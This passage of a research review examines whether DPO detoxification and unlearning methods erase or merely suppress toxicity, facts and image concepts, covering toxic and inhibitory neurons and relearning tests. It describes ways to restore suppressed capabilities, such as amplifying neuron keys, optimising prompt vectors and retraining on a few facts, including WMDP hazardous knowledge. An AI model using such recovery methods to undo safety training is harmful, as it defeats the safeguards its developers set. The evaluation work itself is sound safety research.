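The offset seems to come from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of their value vectors moved in the direction opposite to the offset, but inactive neurons in GPT-2, which uses GELU, have a small negative activity, so these changes add to the offset. For example, if a value vector moves by −0.01 along the offset's direction and the neuron's activity is −0.1, the neuron adds 0.001 in the direction of the offset. If all 4,096 neurons in a layer did the same, together they would add about 4.

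The evidence for this account is a match between directions. A more direct test would be to subtract the offset from the trained model's residual stream and see whether toxicity returns.

Lee and colleagues also studied Llama 2 7B, whose MLP neurons multiply two signals, one of which acts as a gate. DPO turned off the model's toxic neurons mainly through their gates, again barely changing the weights.

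They suspect the changes are so small and widespread because DPO discourages large departures from the original model's output. Jain and colleagues, who found wrappers in fine-tuned networks, fine-tuned without this constraint.

### Bringing the toxicity back

To test whether the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues took the seven whose value vectors were closest to the probe and multiplied their keys by 10, without further training.

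| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After DPO, seven keys multiplied by 10 | 0.458 | 23.30 |

Toxicity returned to its original level. Perplexity did not rise, which suggests that the amplified neurons still responded mainly to suitable contexts. If they had promoted swear words in every context, the model would have predicted ordinary text less well.

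By the formula above, multiplying a key by 10 makes a neuron fire more strongly where it was already active, but it cannot make an inactive neuron fire, because the sign of x·k stays the same. Lee and colleagues describe the edit as enlarging the region in which the neurons fire. That can happen in GPT-2 when a neuron has a negative bias, a term the formula omits. But part of the effect probably comes from amplifying activity that remained after DPO, rather than from undoing what DPO did.

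The close match between 0.458 and 0.453 also means little, because it depends on the number of neurons and the factor of 10. Applying the same edit to the original model would show how much toxicity these seven neurons can add when nothing has suppressed them. The experiment is still good evidence against deletion, because the edit supplied no toxic text and used value vectors almost identical to those from pretraining.

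### How much the toxic neurons explain

Toxic neurons can bring toxicity back, but this does not show that toxicity fell because their activation was lowered. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether it did in GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier paper, is also an author of this one.

They trained each model with DPO on the same kind of pairs and identified the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe. They then used activation patching on the original model, setting those neurons to their average activity after DPO and letting the others respond. The patch produced only 23.9% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma, so quieter toxic neurons account for only part of DPO's effect. When they counted only neurons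 that promote recognisably toxic tokens, the shares ranged from 0.4% to 19.7%.

The share depends on the method. Two workshop abstracts from the same project give other figures, 31.8% in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* and 4.9% in *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO*, the second based on projections onto a probe. Patching in an average also removes word-to-word variation, and self-repair by other neurons could hide part of the effect. But the shares are so far below 100% that the original explanation is unlikely to hold even allowing for these problems.

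Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changes the activity of neurons throughout the MLP layers. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less in the toxic direction and the rest wrote more, for a net reduction in toxicity. When the researchers patched in only the changes that increased writing in the toxic direction, toxicity rose in all four models, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2.

### Bypassing and opposing

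A network can suppress a component's effect by bypassing it or by opposing it. A bypassed component stops activating because its input no longer triggers it. An opposed component stays active, but other components, such as the inhibitory neurons in the next section, cancel its output.

Suppose a component originally adds 4 to an output and nothing else contributes. The table shows three ways to bring the output to 0.

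| Network | Component adds | Others add | Output without the component | Output with the component's original activity patched in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Opposed | 4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | −3 | −3 | 1 |

The component's activity falls under bypassing and stays the same under opposition, so recording it gives a first indication of which is happening. Patching measures how much the fall matters. Restoring the original activity brings back all of the lost output in the bypassed network, none in the opposed network and a quarter in the mixed one. Yang and colleagues patched in the other direction, from the trained model into the original. In the mixed network, this would lower the output from 4 to 3, again a quarter of the total effect. In a real network, the two directions can give different results because the other components respond to the patch.

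The distinction also determines how an experimenter can recover the capability. Ablating the components that oppose another component restores its effect. For a bypassed component, the experimenter has to reverse the change in its input, patch in its old activity or amplify what is left of it, as Lee and colleagues did. A single change can both bypass a component and oppose its effect. The offset that keeps the activations of toxic neurons low also continues through the residual stream, where it may directly lower the logits of toxic words.

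Yang and colleagues divide the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO into four groups, by whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Every such neuron falls into one of these groups, so the groups are a way of sorting the changes rather than four separate mechanisms.

The sign of a neuron's contribution is the product of these two signs. Before DPO, neurons with toxic value vectors and positive activity pushed the stream towards toxicity. So did neurons with anti-toxic value vectors and negative activity, since writing a negative amount of an anti-toxic vector has a toxic effect. DPO weakened both groups' push. The other two groups already pushed away from toxicity, and DPO strengthened their push, which is opposition. The average toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier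 than the earlier study's.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | Original with weakened toxic pushes patched | Original with all four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.337 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.307 | 0.138 |

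In GPT-2, the weakened pushes alone account for about 98% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. This fits the bypassing account better than the 23.9% figure does, although the pushes come from about 33,000 neurons rather than a few toxic ones. In Llama they account for only 12%, and most of the reduction appears when the experimenters add the strengthened opposition. Gemma and Mistral fall in between, at a little over 60%. These shares could change if the experimenters patched the groups in a different order. Patching all four groups can reduce toxicity more than DPO did, because it leaves out the neurons that DPO moved toward toxicity.

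### Whether the capability survived

The two papers disagree about how DPO reduces toxicity, but both describe the result as suppression. Yang and colleagues write that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked". In support, they reproduced much of DPO's effect without changing any weights. They changed the activity of 55% of the neurons in each group by 1%, in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.203 and Llama's to 0.241, about the same as DPO. The capability survives this edit, since the experimenters can switch the edit off.

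Their evidence about the models trained with DPO is less direct, because they did not try to bring the toxicity back. They infer that the capability survived mainly from how little the models changed. Small changes don't settle the question, because changes of that size were enough to halve the toxicity. Lee and colleagues' scaling experiment is stronger evidence, but it covers older models. All the trained models still produced some toxic text, so at least part of the machinery must have remained. Neither study compares the trained models with one that never learned from toxic text.

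### Concepts erased from image generators

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction for diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in steps, guided by a prompt. They separate methods that steer the guidance away from a concept from methods that destroy the model's knowledge of it. They used seven methods to erase 13 objects and art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the erased concept in at most 4.4% of images. They then optimised an artificial word vector to make each model draw the concept. The concept returned in 71.2% of images after UCE, a method that edits the weights linking text to image, but in only 6.3% after a method called STEREO and 0.6% after gradient ascent. In another test, the original model ran the first 10 of the 50 steps and the erased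 model finished the image. The concept then appeared in 21.2% of images with STEREO, compared with 3.2% with gradient ascent. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.2% of images after gradient ascent, compared with 75.0% after UCE, so some of the apparent destruction may be general damage. The fitted word vector and the partly finished image also supply some information about the concept. Lu and colleagues did not run these tests on a generator trained without the concept, so it is unclear how much of each recovery came from knowledge the erased model had kept.

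## Facts hidden by inhibitory neurons in language models

In the toxicity experiments, training both weakened the neurons that promote toxic words and strengthened others that oppose them. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025, a different group from the Yang and colleagues who studied toxicity) argue that when developers make a language model forget facts, the forgetting comes mostly from opposing neurons. They argue that the neurons that produce an answer keep working, while other neurons learn to lower its probability. They call these other neurons "spurious unlearning neurons", and this report calls them inhibitory neurons. Their retraining experiments give good evidence that several unlearning methods leave facts in the model, but the evidence that inhibitory neurons hide these facts is much weaker.

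### Making a model forget facts about famous people

The experimenters used instruction-following versions of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, each with about 3 billion weights. The facts came from *FaithUn* (2025), a benchmark with 664 questions about 200 celebrities, such as which country Donald Trump is from. The forget set was 5% of these questions, or about 33. Another 10% formed the retain set, and 70% were used to test whether the models kept other facts about celebrities. The models had learned all these facts in pretraining, so the task is realistic, but there is no model without the facts to use as a reference.

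Yang and colleagues compared several common unlearning methods. Gradient ascent, also used in the experiments on logical formulas, raises the loss on the forget set. It doesn't protect other knowledge, so it can ruin a model. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

Two methods come from preference training. For DPO, the experimenters used the correct answer as the rejected continuation and "I can't answer the question" as the preferred one. NPO (negative preference optimisation) drops the preferred continuation, which leaves the loss

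−log σ(−β log N)

where N is again the probability of the rejected answer divided by its probability in the original model. As N approaches zero, this loss flattens out, so training pushes less on an answer that is already improbable. Gradient ascent has no such brake.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the activity of one layer towards a random direction whenever the model reads text from the forget set. KLUE, a method from *FaithUn*, applies gradient difference to only the 10% of MLP neurons that seem most closely tied to the facts. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes other methods that train the model to answer "I don't know" or to give a plausible alternative answer.

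Each test question had three options, so a model that guessed would get about a third right. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning once a model did no better than that on the forget set.

### Positive and negative influence

To see what had changed inside the models, they gave each neuron an influence score:

A = h · ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activity on one token, P is the probability of the correct answer and ∂P/∂h is the gradient of P with respect to h. A neuron with a positive score supports the correct answer, and one with a negative score works against it. In this study, "neuron" also covers single values inside attention heads.

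Each neuron has one score per token. Yang and colleagues took the highest score as the neuron's positive influence and the lowest as its negative influence, then averaged each over the forget set. They compared two changes after unlearning: a fall in positive influence, which would suggest that the model had lost the fact, and a stronger negative influence, which would suggest that the model was suppressing it. They ignored changes in the opposite direction, such as a rise in positive influence.

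Suppose three neurons add 4, 1 and −2 to an answer's score, for a total of 3, and are active on one token and inactive on the others. Unlearning could lower the total to −1 by strengthening the third neuron's contribution from −2 to −6, which hides the fact, or by reducing the first's from 4 to 0, which erases it. If each neuron's influence were the amount it adds, hiding the fact would only raise negative influence by 4, and erasing it would only lower positive influence by 4. Comparing the changes in positive and negative influence would then show whether the fact was hidden or erased.

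For most methods, negative influence rose more than positive influence fell. After gradient difference, positive influence fell only in the last layers. Negative influence rose mainly in the queries and keys of attention heads, which determine how much each token attends to the others. Yang and colleagues suggest that inhibitory neurons there cut the links between tokens that the model needs to recall a fact.

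### Retraining on a few of the facts

Yang and colleagues checked whether the facts were only hidden by retraining each model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and testing it on the rest. In a separate test, they retrained on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any of three learning rates, averaged over three runs. The last row shows their own method, SSIUU.

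| Method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% | Llama, instructions | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 30% | Qwen, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.42 | 73.33 | 16.71 | 52.63 | 66.67 | 63.64 |
| Gradient difference | 48.13 | 54.76 | 33.33 | 27.78 | 42.86 | 23.33 |
| DPO | 31.58 | 46.67 | 15.34 | 47.62 | 58.82 | 36.36 |
| NPO | 18.33 | 18.75 | 18.62 | 23.33 | 47.91 | 18.18 |
| RMU | 52.63 | 75.53 | 14.29 | 42.11 | 46.67 | 23.81 |
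| KLUE | 57.14 | 62.96 | 28.33 | 33.33 | 47.92 | 22.73 |
| SSIUU | 14.81 | 14.29 | 13.33 | 4.76 | 29.41 | 13.04 |

All the models started at 0% because the experimenters kept only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. This makes the scores look more dramatic than they are, since a model that merely guessed afresh after retraining would get about 33% of these questions right. The Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent, RMU and KLUE scored far above that level, so they must have kept many of the answers. But no Llama model scored above 33.33% after training on unrelated instructions, so those results don't show that any fact returned. Only the Qwen model unlearned with gradient ascent showed clear recovery after that training.

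The samples are also small. If a model answers a third of 33 questions correctly, it misses 22. Retraining on a tenth of those uses two or three facts and leaves about 20 for testing. The score of 68.42% matches 13 correct answers out of 19. Each fact is then worth about five percentage points, so small gaps between methods mean little.

Retraining may also act on something more general than the individual facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the recovery in such tests to sentence forms that the retraining text shares with the forgotten material. In one of its experiments, about 24 steps of training on such text restored almost all of that material. Celebrity questions also resemble one another in form, so retraining on a few might undo a general tendency to answer them wrongly, though the correct answers would still have to come from the model.

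### Penalising new inhibition

SSIUU (suppressing spurious unlearning neurons for robust unlearning) is gradient difference with a penalty on changes in negative influence:

L = L_GD + λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ(t) − Aᵢ(t−1))²

L_GD is the gradient difference loss, t is the current training step and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, the method scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, and the sum covers the weights with negative scores. Because the penalty limits how much inhibition can build up, training should have to lower the answer's probability by weakening the neurons that support the answer.

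The penalty compares each step with the one before it, not with the original model. A change of 1 in a single step adds 1 to the penalty, but the same change spread over 100 equal steps adds only 0.01 in total, so inhibition can grow slowly with little penalty. Even so, Yang and colleagues found much less new negative influence with SSIUU than with gradient difference, and positive influence fell across many more parts of the model.

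The penalty reduced recovery on Llama from 48.13% to 14.81% after retraining on 10% of the forget set, and from 54.76% to 14.29% after retraining on 30%. The model also kept slightly more of its knowledge about other celebrities. Its accuracy there was 84.70%, compared with 81.03% for gradient difference and 89.22% before unlearning. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for the inhibitory account, because the experimenters intervened on the proposed cause and recovery fell.

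The evidence would be stronger with a control that penalized randomly chosen weights, since that might also have helped simply by restraining training. Yang and colleagues also looked at accuracy after retraining attacks on the same benchmark when they chose λ. The model was highly vulnerable at a tenth of the value they chose, and it began to lose other facts at ten times that value. SSIUU was therefore partly tuned to the test on which it came first, while the other methods mostly used settings from earlier studies.

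NPO comes close to SSIUU on Llama, where the gaps of 3.5 to 5.3 points amount to about one fact, but it did more damage to other celebrity knowledge, with accuracy of 77.59%. The difference is much clearer on Qwen, where it exceeds 18 points for both kinds of retraining on forgotten facts. NPO's low scores on Llama also call for some caution, because *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that NPO tends to suppress the exact answer while the model still produces paraphrases of it.

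For either method, a score below 33% could mean that the facts are gone or that retraining hardly changed the model's wrong choices, so it doesn't prove deletion.

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors that the model first had to learn. They scored answers by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer. A mismatched answer scores about 20 on average. Retraining on 10% of the forget set raised SSIUU's score from 17.75 to 31.82 and gradient difference's from 19.32 to 45.41. After retraining on unrelated instructions, the two scored nearly the same, at 21.08 and 20.98. The study did not include a model that had learned only about the other authors, so it is unclear how much of the gains from retraining on the forget set comes from relearning the style of the answers.

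### When the answer's probability changes

The influence score depends on the gradient, and the gradient depends on the current probability of the answer. In the three-neuron example, let z be the total score and

P = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Each neuron's influence is its contribution multiplied by P(1 − P). This factor is 0.045 in the original network, where the model is nearly certain, and 0.197 in both altered networks, so a neuron's influence grows more than fourfold even if its contribution stays the same.

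| Network | Contributions | P | Influence scores | Fall in positive influence | Rise in negative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 1, −2 | 0.953 | 0.181, 0.045, −0.090 | | |
| Fact hidden | 4, 1, −6 | 0.269 | 0.786, 0.197, −1.180 | 0 | 1.089 |
| Fact erased | 0, 1, −2 | 0.269 | 0, 0.197, −0.393 | 0.181 | 0.303 |

In the network with the fact erased, the only change is the loss of the neuron that supplied the fact. Yet measured negative influence rises more than positive influence falls, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that a fact is hidden. The distortion depends on P. If P fell to 0.01, the factor would be about 0.01 and the scores of all unchanged neurons would shrink.

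Yang and colleagues also found that after unlearning with gradient difference, positive influence rose in many neurons, often in the same layers as negative influence. They interpret this as competition between the two, but a larger gradient alone would also increase both.

Like the pruning score that Jain and colleagues used, A only approximates the effect of removing a neuron. For the first neuron in the original network, A predicts that P will fall by 0.181, but it actually falls by 0.684. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) showed a similar effect in small recurrent networks, where scores of this kind shrank towards zero as the network became more saturated, even though its accuracy rose from 90.1% to 100%.

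Gradient-based estimates can also be unreliable in language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with the actual effects of activation patching and found only a weak relation (R² = 0.27). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how later layers respond to a change, and show that this can alter an estimate's sign as well as its size. *AtP* (2024) found that gradients miss many important queries and keys, because a head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token hardly responds to small changes. Yang and colleagues found most of the inhibition in these same places. If unlearning made such heads spread their attention over more tokens, gradients could start to detect influences that already existed, making them look new.

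### The missing ablation

The most direct test of the inhibitory account would be to disable the suspected neurons and see whether the facts return. *Erase or Hide?* does not include this experiment.

Setting the neurons to zero would not be enough to show that a fact is hidden. In the three-neuron example, removing the third neuron raises P from 0.269 to 0.993 when the fact is hidden, but also to 0.731 when it is erased, because that neuron opposed the answer from the start. Returning the neuron to its original contribution of −2 restores P to 0.953 when the fact is hidden and leaves it at 0.269 when it is erased. A good experiment would also restore randomly chosen neurons to their original contributions as a control. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) used a similar control for a method that makes models forget by turning down selected neurons. Turning down equally many random neurons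 in the same layers left the models close to their original behaviour.

Yang and colleagues show that retraining changes the influence scores. The correlation between scores before and after retraining was 0.73 for gradient ascent, 0.87 for NPO and 0.99 for SSIUU, which matches the order of their recovery rates. But gradient difference had about the same correlation as NPO, and the facts it had unlearned returned far more often than NPO's on Llama.

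Better evidence of hiding comes from the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activity into token probabilities as if it were the last layer. The experimenters compared the correct answer with one wrong answer, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. After gradient difference, accuracy was only about 20% in layers 18 to 27. Accuracy that far below chance requires information about the right answer, much as the reversed ranking in the autoencoder still carried information about the hidden feature. However, that information might lie in the inhibition itself, since neurons that lower a particular answer's probability must encode which answer it is.

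SSIUU brought logit lens accuracy to about chance, which is consistent with deletion. But like a probe, a logit lens can miss information stored in a different form. Lee, Kim and Jo give an example in which an answer was 80% erased as measured by the logit lens, but 21% erased as measured by activation patching.

### Late neurons that fire differently

An earlier study did intervene on unlearned models. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used DPO and gradient difference to make LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B forget ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter. They then restored parts of the original model, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured recovery as

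1 − (error after restoration)/(error before restoration)

where the error is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits. A value of 1 means complete recovery.

Hong and colleagues first restored the value vectors, which determine what each MLP neuron writes when it fires. Recovery was below 0.001 in every layer, so unlearning had made almost no important changes to these vectors. Restoring how strongly the neurons fired in the last two or three layers brought recovery to 0.8 or more. Restoring the output of the attention heads gave more than 0.3 in the middle layers, partly because it changed how later MLP neurons fired. When the researchers prevented that change, restoring attention gave at most about 0.08 in LLaMA2 and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring late MLP activity still gave 0.8 or more.

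Their result may be compatible with the inhibition that Yang and colleagues located in attention, because a change in queries and keys could alter what reaches the late MLP layers and so have most of its effect there. This is only a possibility, since the two studies used different models and measures. The restoration also does not show whether the late neurons had stopped promoting the answer or started suppressing it, because it reverses both changes at once.

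Hong and colleagues conclude that the methods change how a model retrieves knowledge but leave the knowledge itself in place. Their experiment supports the claim that the knowledge remains only for the value vectors. The restored activity came from the original model, so the recovery shows only that the later parts of the network still work, as with the two-weight network whose input was cut. Knowledge may also lie in the weights that determine when neurons fire.

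With four unlearning methods, answers to questions unrelated to the target concepts also drifted away from the original model's answers as training continued. This drift is easier to explain if unlearning changed late neurons that many answers share than if it removed only the chosen knowledge.

Later work partly supports this. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearned models' internal activity stayed very similar to the original model's through the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverged sharply. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), certain attention heads remained active in models that had only superficially forgotten a fact. However, *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports that training only the last two layers led to poor unlearning. Unlearning may therefore need changes in earlier layers, even if their effect appears mainly in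 later ones.

Lee and colleagues also found that some unlearning methods erase more than others. They patched hidden states from unlearned 1-billion-weight Llama models into the original model and measured how much this damaged its recall of facts about TOFU's invented authors. A score of 0 meant that recall was fully intact, and 1 meant as much damage as patching in a reference model's hidden states. Gradient difference scored 0.515, NPO 0.619 and RMU 0.667, while training the model to say "I don't know" scored only 0.251. One such model scored 0.624 on yes/no questions and below 0.05 on every other type, so an unlearned model can lose some facts internally while keeping most of the others.

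## Relearning facts that language models were trained to forget

Relearning is the oldest way to test for a memory that can no longer be recalled. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them after intervals of about 20 minutes to a month. He called the share of the original learning time that he saved "savings". If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn, the savings are (20 − 12)/20, or 40%. This is evidence of memory only if a comparable new list would still take 20 minutes, and relearning tests on networks need the same control.

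Hinton and Plaut (1987) described a related effect in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. Each connection in their network had a slow weight and a fast weight that decayed. The network learned a set of associations, and later learning interfered with them. When Hinton and Plaut retrained it on just a few of the old associations, the others improved too, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the changes from the later learning. This is stronger evidence of memory than savings, since the retraining data did not include these other associations.

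Researchers can test unlearning by retraining a model on everything it was meant to forget, which risks teaching it those facts again, or by retraining it on other data.

### Up to a hundred requests to forget

Xu and colleagues mostly retrained models on the forgotten material itself. They trained Yi-6B, a language model with about 6 billion weights, to forget scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen-2.5-7B to forget mathematics problems. Each model received between one and 100 requests to forget, one after another, each with its own forget set. The researchers then fine-tuned each model once on all the data in its forget sets.

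Yi-6B originally scored 78.9% accuracy on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. After a single unlearning request, relearning brought forget-set accuracy back to about 77% for several methods. The table shows the results, in percent, of repeated unlearning requests with gradient ascent.

| Learning rate of unlearning | Requests | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
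|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 36.3 | 70.5 | 36.1 | 58.7 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Xu and colleagues sort such results into four regimes. Forgetting is reversible if relearning nearly restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also greatly reduces accuracy on the retain set. Unlearning aims for irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, in which the model permanently loses the forget set but keeps its other abilities. Single unlearning requests mostly produced reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. The top two rows are reversible and catastrophic, and the bottom row is irreversible and catastrophic. The third row falls between regimes, which have no exact boundaries.

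Retraining can also cause an irreversible result. When the experimenters instead used gradient difference at the higher learning rate with six requests, the unlearned model still scored 77.0% on the forget set. One pass of relearning lowered the score to 61.6%, doing more damage than the unlearning had.

The catastrophic cases are weak evidence about specific facts. A model that had never seen these abstracts and programs would still predict many of their words, so an accuracy near zero on both sets indicates a broken model. Qwen-2.5-7B was also broken after six unlearning requests with gradient ascent. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, fell from 80.1% to 0%, and relearning raised it to 83.2%. Some of what relearning restored must have been the general ability to do arithmetic and write an answer, which the requests had not targeted.

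### What a pass through the forget set can teach

Many relearned models did better on the forget set than the original model, which is evidence that retraining taught them something. After 100 unlearning requests using NPO with a penalty for changing its behaviour on the retain set, relearning took Yi-6B to 83.8% on the forget set, about five points above its original accuracy, while its retain-set accuracy was almost the same as before. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may reorganise representations in a way that helps later learning. A simpler explanation is that another pass through any text makes a model better at predicting it. Giving the original model the same extra pass would distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report this control.

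Varying the retraining data is more informative. The experimenters retrained a Yi-6B model that had 0% accuracy on the forget set after 100 unlearning requests, using the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text. The amount of data is given as a share of the forget set's size, and the entries are accuracy on the forget set in percent.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
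|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

The model regained most of its accuracy without seeing the forgotten documents again, since neither the retain set nor the unrelated text contained them. But this model was broken in general, and any ordinary text might have repaired it. The paper does not give a reference model's accuracy on the forgotten documents, so we cannot tell how much of the 75.9% is memory of them.

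Xu and colleagues also looked for signs of reversibility inside the models. For each layer they compared the original and unlearned models' activity in terms of its main direction of variation, its average position and its overall geometry. They also measured how sensitive the loss was to each weight. Their summary measure is

D = (1/L) Σ √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²)

where L is the number of layers, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the shifts in a layer's average activity along the two directions in which the original model's activity varied most. For Yi-6B after 100 requests with gradient ascent, D was about 10 to 12 at the two lower learning rates, where the model recovered, and 133 at the highest, where it did not.

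This makes D a useful warning sign within one experiment, but its values do not transfer well to others. A Llama-3-8B-Instruct model unlearned with gradient ascent had D = 2.56 and recovered from 0.0% to 77.2%. Another, unlearned with NPO at a higher learning rate, had a smaller shift (D = 1.26) but recovered less, from 20.6% to 43.6%.

Gradient difference combined with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights, was the one method that seemed to achieve irreversible, targeted forgetting. After 50 requests, Yi-6B scored 27.8% on the forget set and 51.4% on the retain set. Retraining on an equal amount of unrelated text raised these scores only to 31.5% and 53.5%. In another run, retraining on half as much retain data raised forget-set accuracy from 37.8% to 46.9%. Retraining on unrelated text had similarly little effect on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B.

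Xu and colleagues are right to call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible", because they did not retrain these models on any of the forget set. In their main experiments, 10% of that set was enough to restore performance. Retraining on half the retain data is also a weak test, since even the ordinary gradient-ascent model regained only 11.2% with 30% of the data and 45.2% with 60%. Unrelated text gives a better comparison, because the full amount brought the gradient-ascent model to 65.7%. The models also lost some of what they were meant to keep, with retain-set accuracy falling by 14 points in the first run.

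*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that the choice of retraining data can change whether unlearning appears robust. Some unlearned models looked robust when retrained on retain data alone, but returned most of the forgotten content when the retraining data also included the forget set. Combining the two kinds of data recovered the most content for every unlearning method. The paper also retrains a reference model in the same way to show how much of the content comes from the retraining itself.

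### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Hinton and Plaut's experiment suggests how to retrain a network on forgotten material without teaching it the answers being tested. Suppose a network answers questions A and B with y_A = g·a and y_B = g·b, where a and b store separate facts and both answers pass through a gate g. The right answers are 4 and −4, and the trained network has g = 2, a = 2 and b = −2. The answer to A doesn't reveal whether the answer to B is positive or negative.

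We silence both answers in one of three ways, then retrain the network in small steps on A alone until y_A is 4 again.

| How the answers were silenced | Answer to B after retraining on A |
|---|---|
| Shared gate set to 0 | −3.1 |
| Both stored facts set to 0 | 0 |
| A separate gate for each fact, both set to 0 | 0 |

With a shared gate, retraining on A reopens the gate, and B returns with the right sign because b is still −2. The training data did not contain that sign, so it must have come from the network. If the stored facts are gone, retraining rebuilds only a. The last row is a false negative because the fact about B is still in the weights, but retraining on A leaves its gate closed.

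Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this idea into a test for language models. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of a model that learned it and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In their example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

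Researchers made Llama 3 8B forget a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth, which contained 157 questions. The facts were the years of 20th-century events, general knowledge from the MMLU benchmark, or hazardous knowledge from WMDP, a benchmark on biological, chemical and cyber risks. They removed overlapping questions from WMDP and grouped the MMLU subjects so that one group would reveal little about another. They tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. The main results cover models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material.

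They report the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's, both after the same retraining. For all three methods and all three kinds of fact from pretraining, the rate was at least 88%. Even when they increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the model's accuracy on the years of events.

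Results were different for facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it random birth years for invented people and then trained it to forget the years. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so little of this knowledge may have been left. Deeb and Roger suggest that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easy to reverse, which fits the findings of Jain and colleagues. If so, benchmarks of invented facts such as TOFU may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. But Deeb and Roger tested only one such dataset.

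Because the birthdays were invented, Deeb and Roger could also run a control with a model that had never learned them. After the same retraining, it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays. This is a little above guessing, perhaps because it is the highest score across several learning rates and stages of training. They had no comparable model for the real facts, so for those, the claim that the training questions did not give away the held-out answers depends on how they built the datasets.

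The researchers also checked that the retraining test could detect hidden facts. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the lower half of its layers, then trained it to forget some of them and keep others by changing only the upper half, so the lower layers must still have held the facts. The training to forget reduced accuracy on the target birthdays from about 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of these raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

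Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test could miss facts if a model hides each one separately, as in the last row of the table above. The test is also hard to apply to skills, because nobody can divide an ability such as writing code into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

### When one fact gives away another

Later experiments have used the same design, including the retraining tests in *Erase or Hide?*, where many facts returned after some unlearning methods. But the design is valid only if the held-out answers are independent of the training data. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a widely used dataset does not meet this requirement (*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*).

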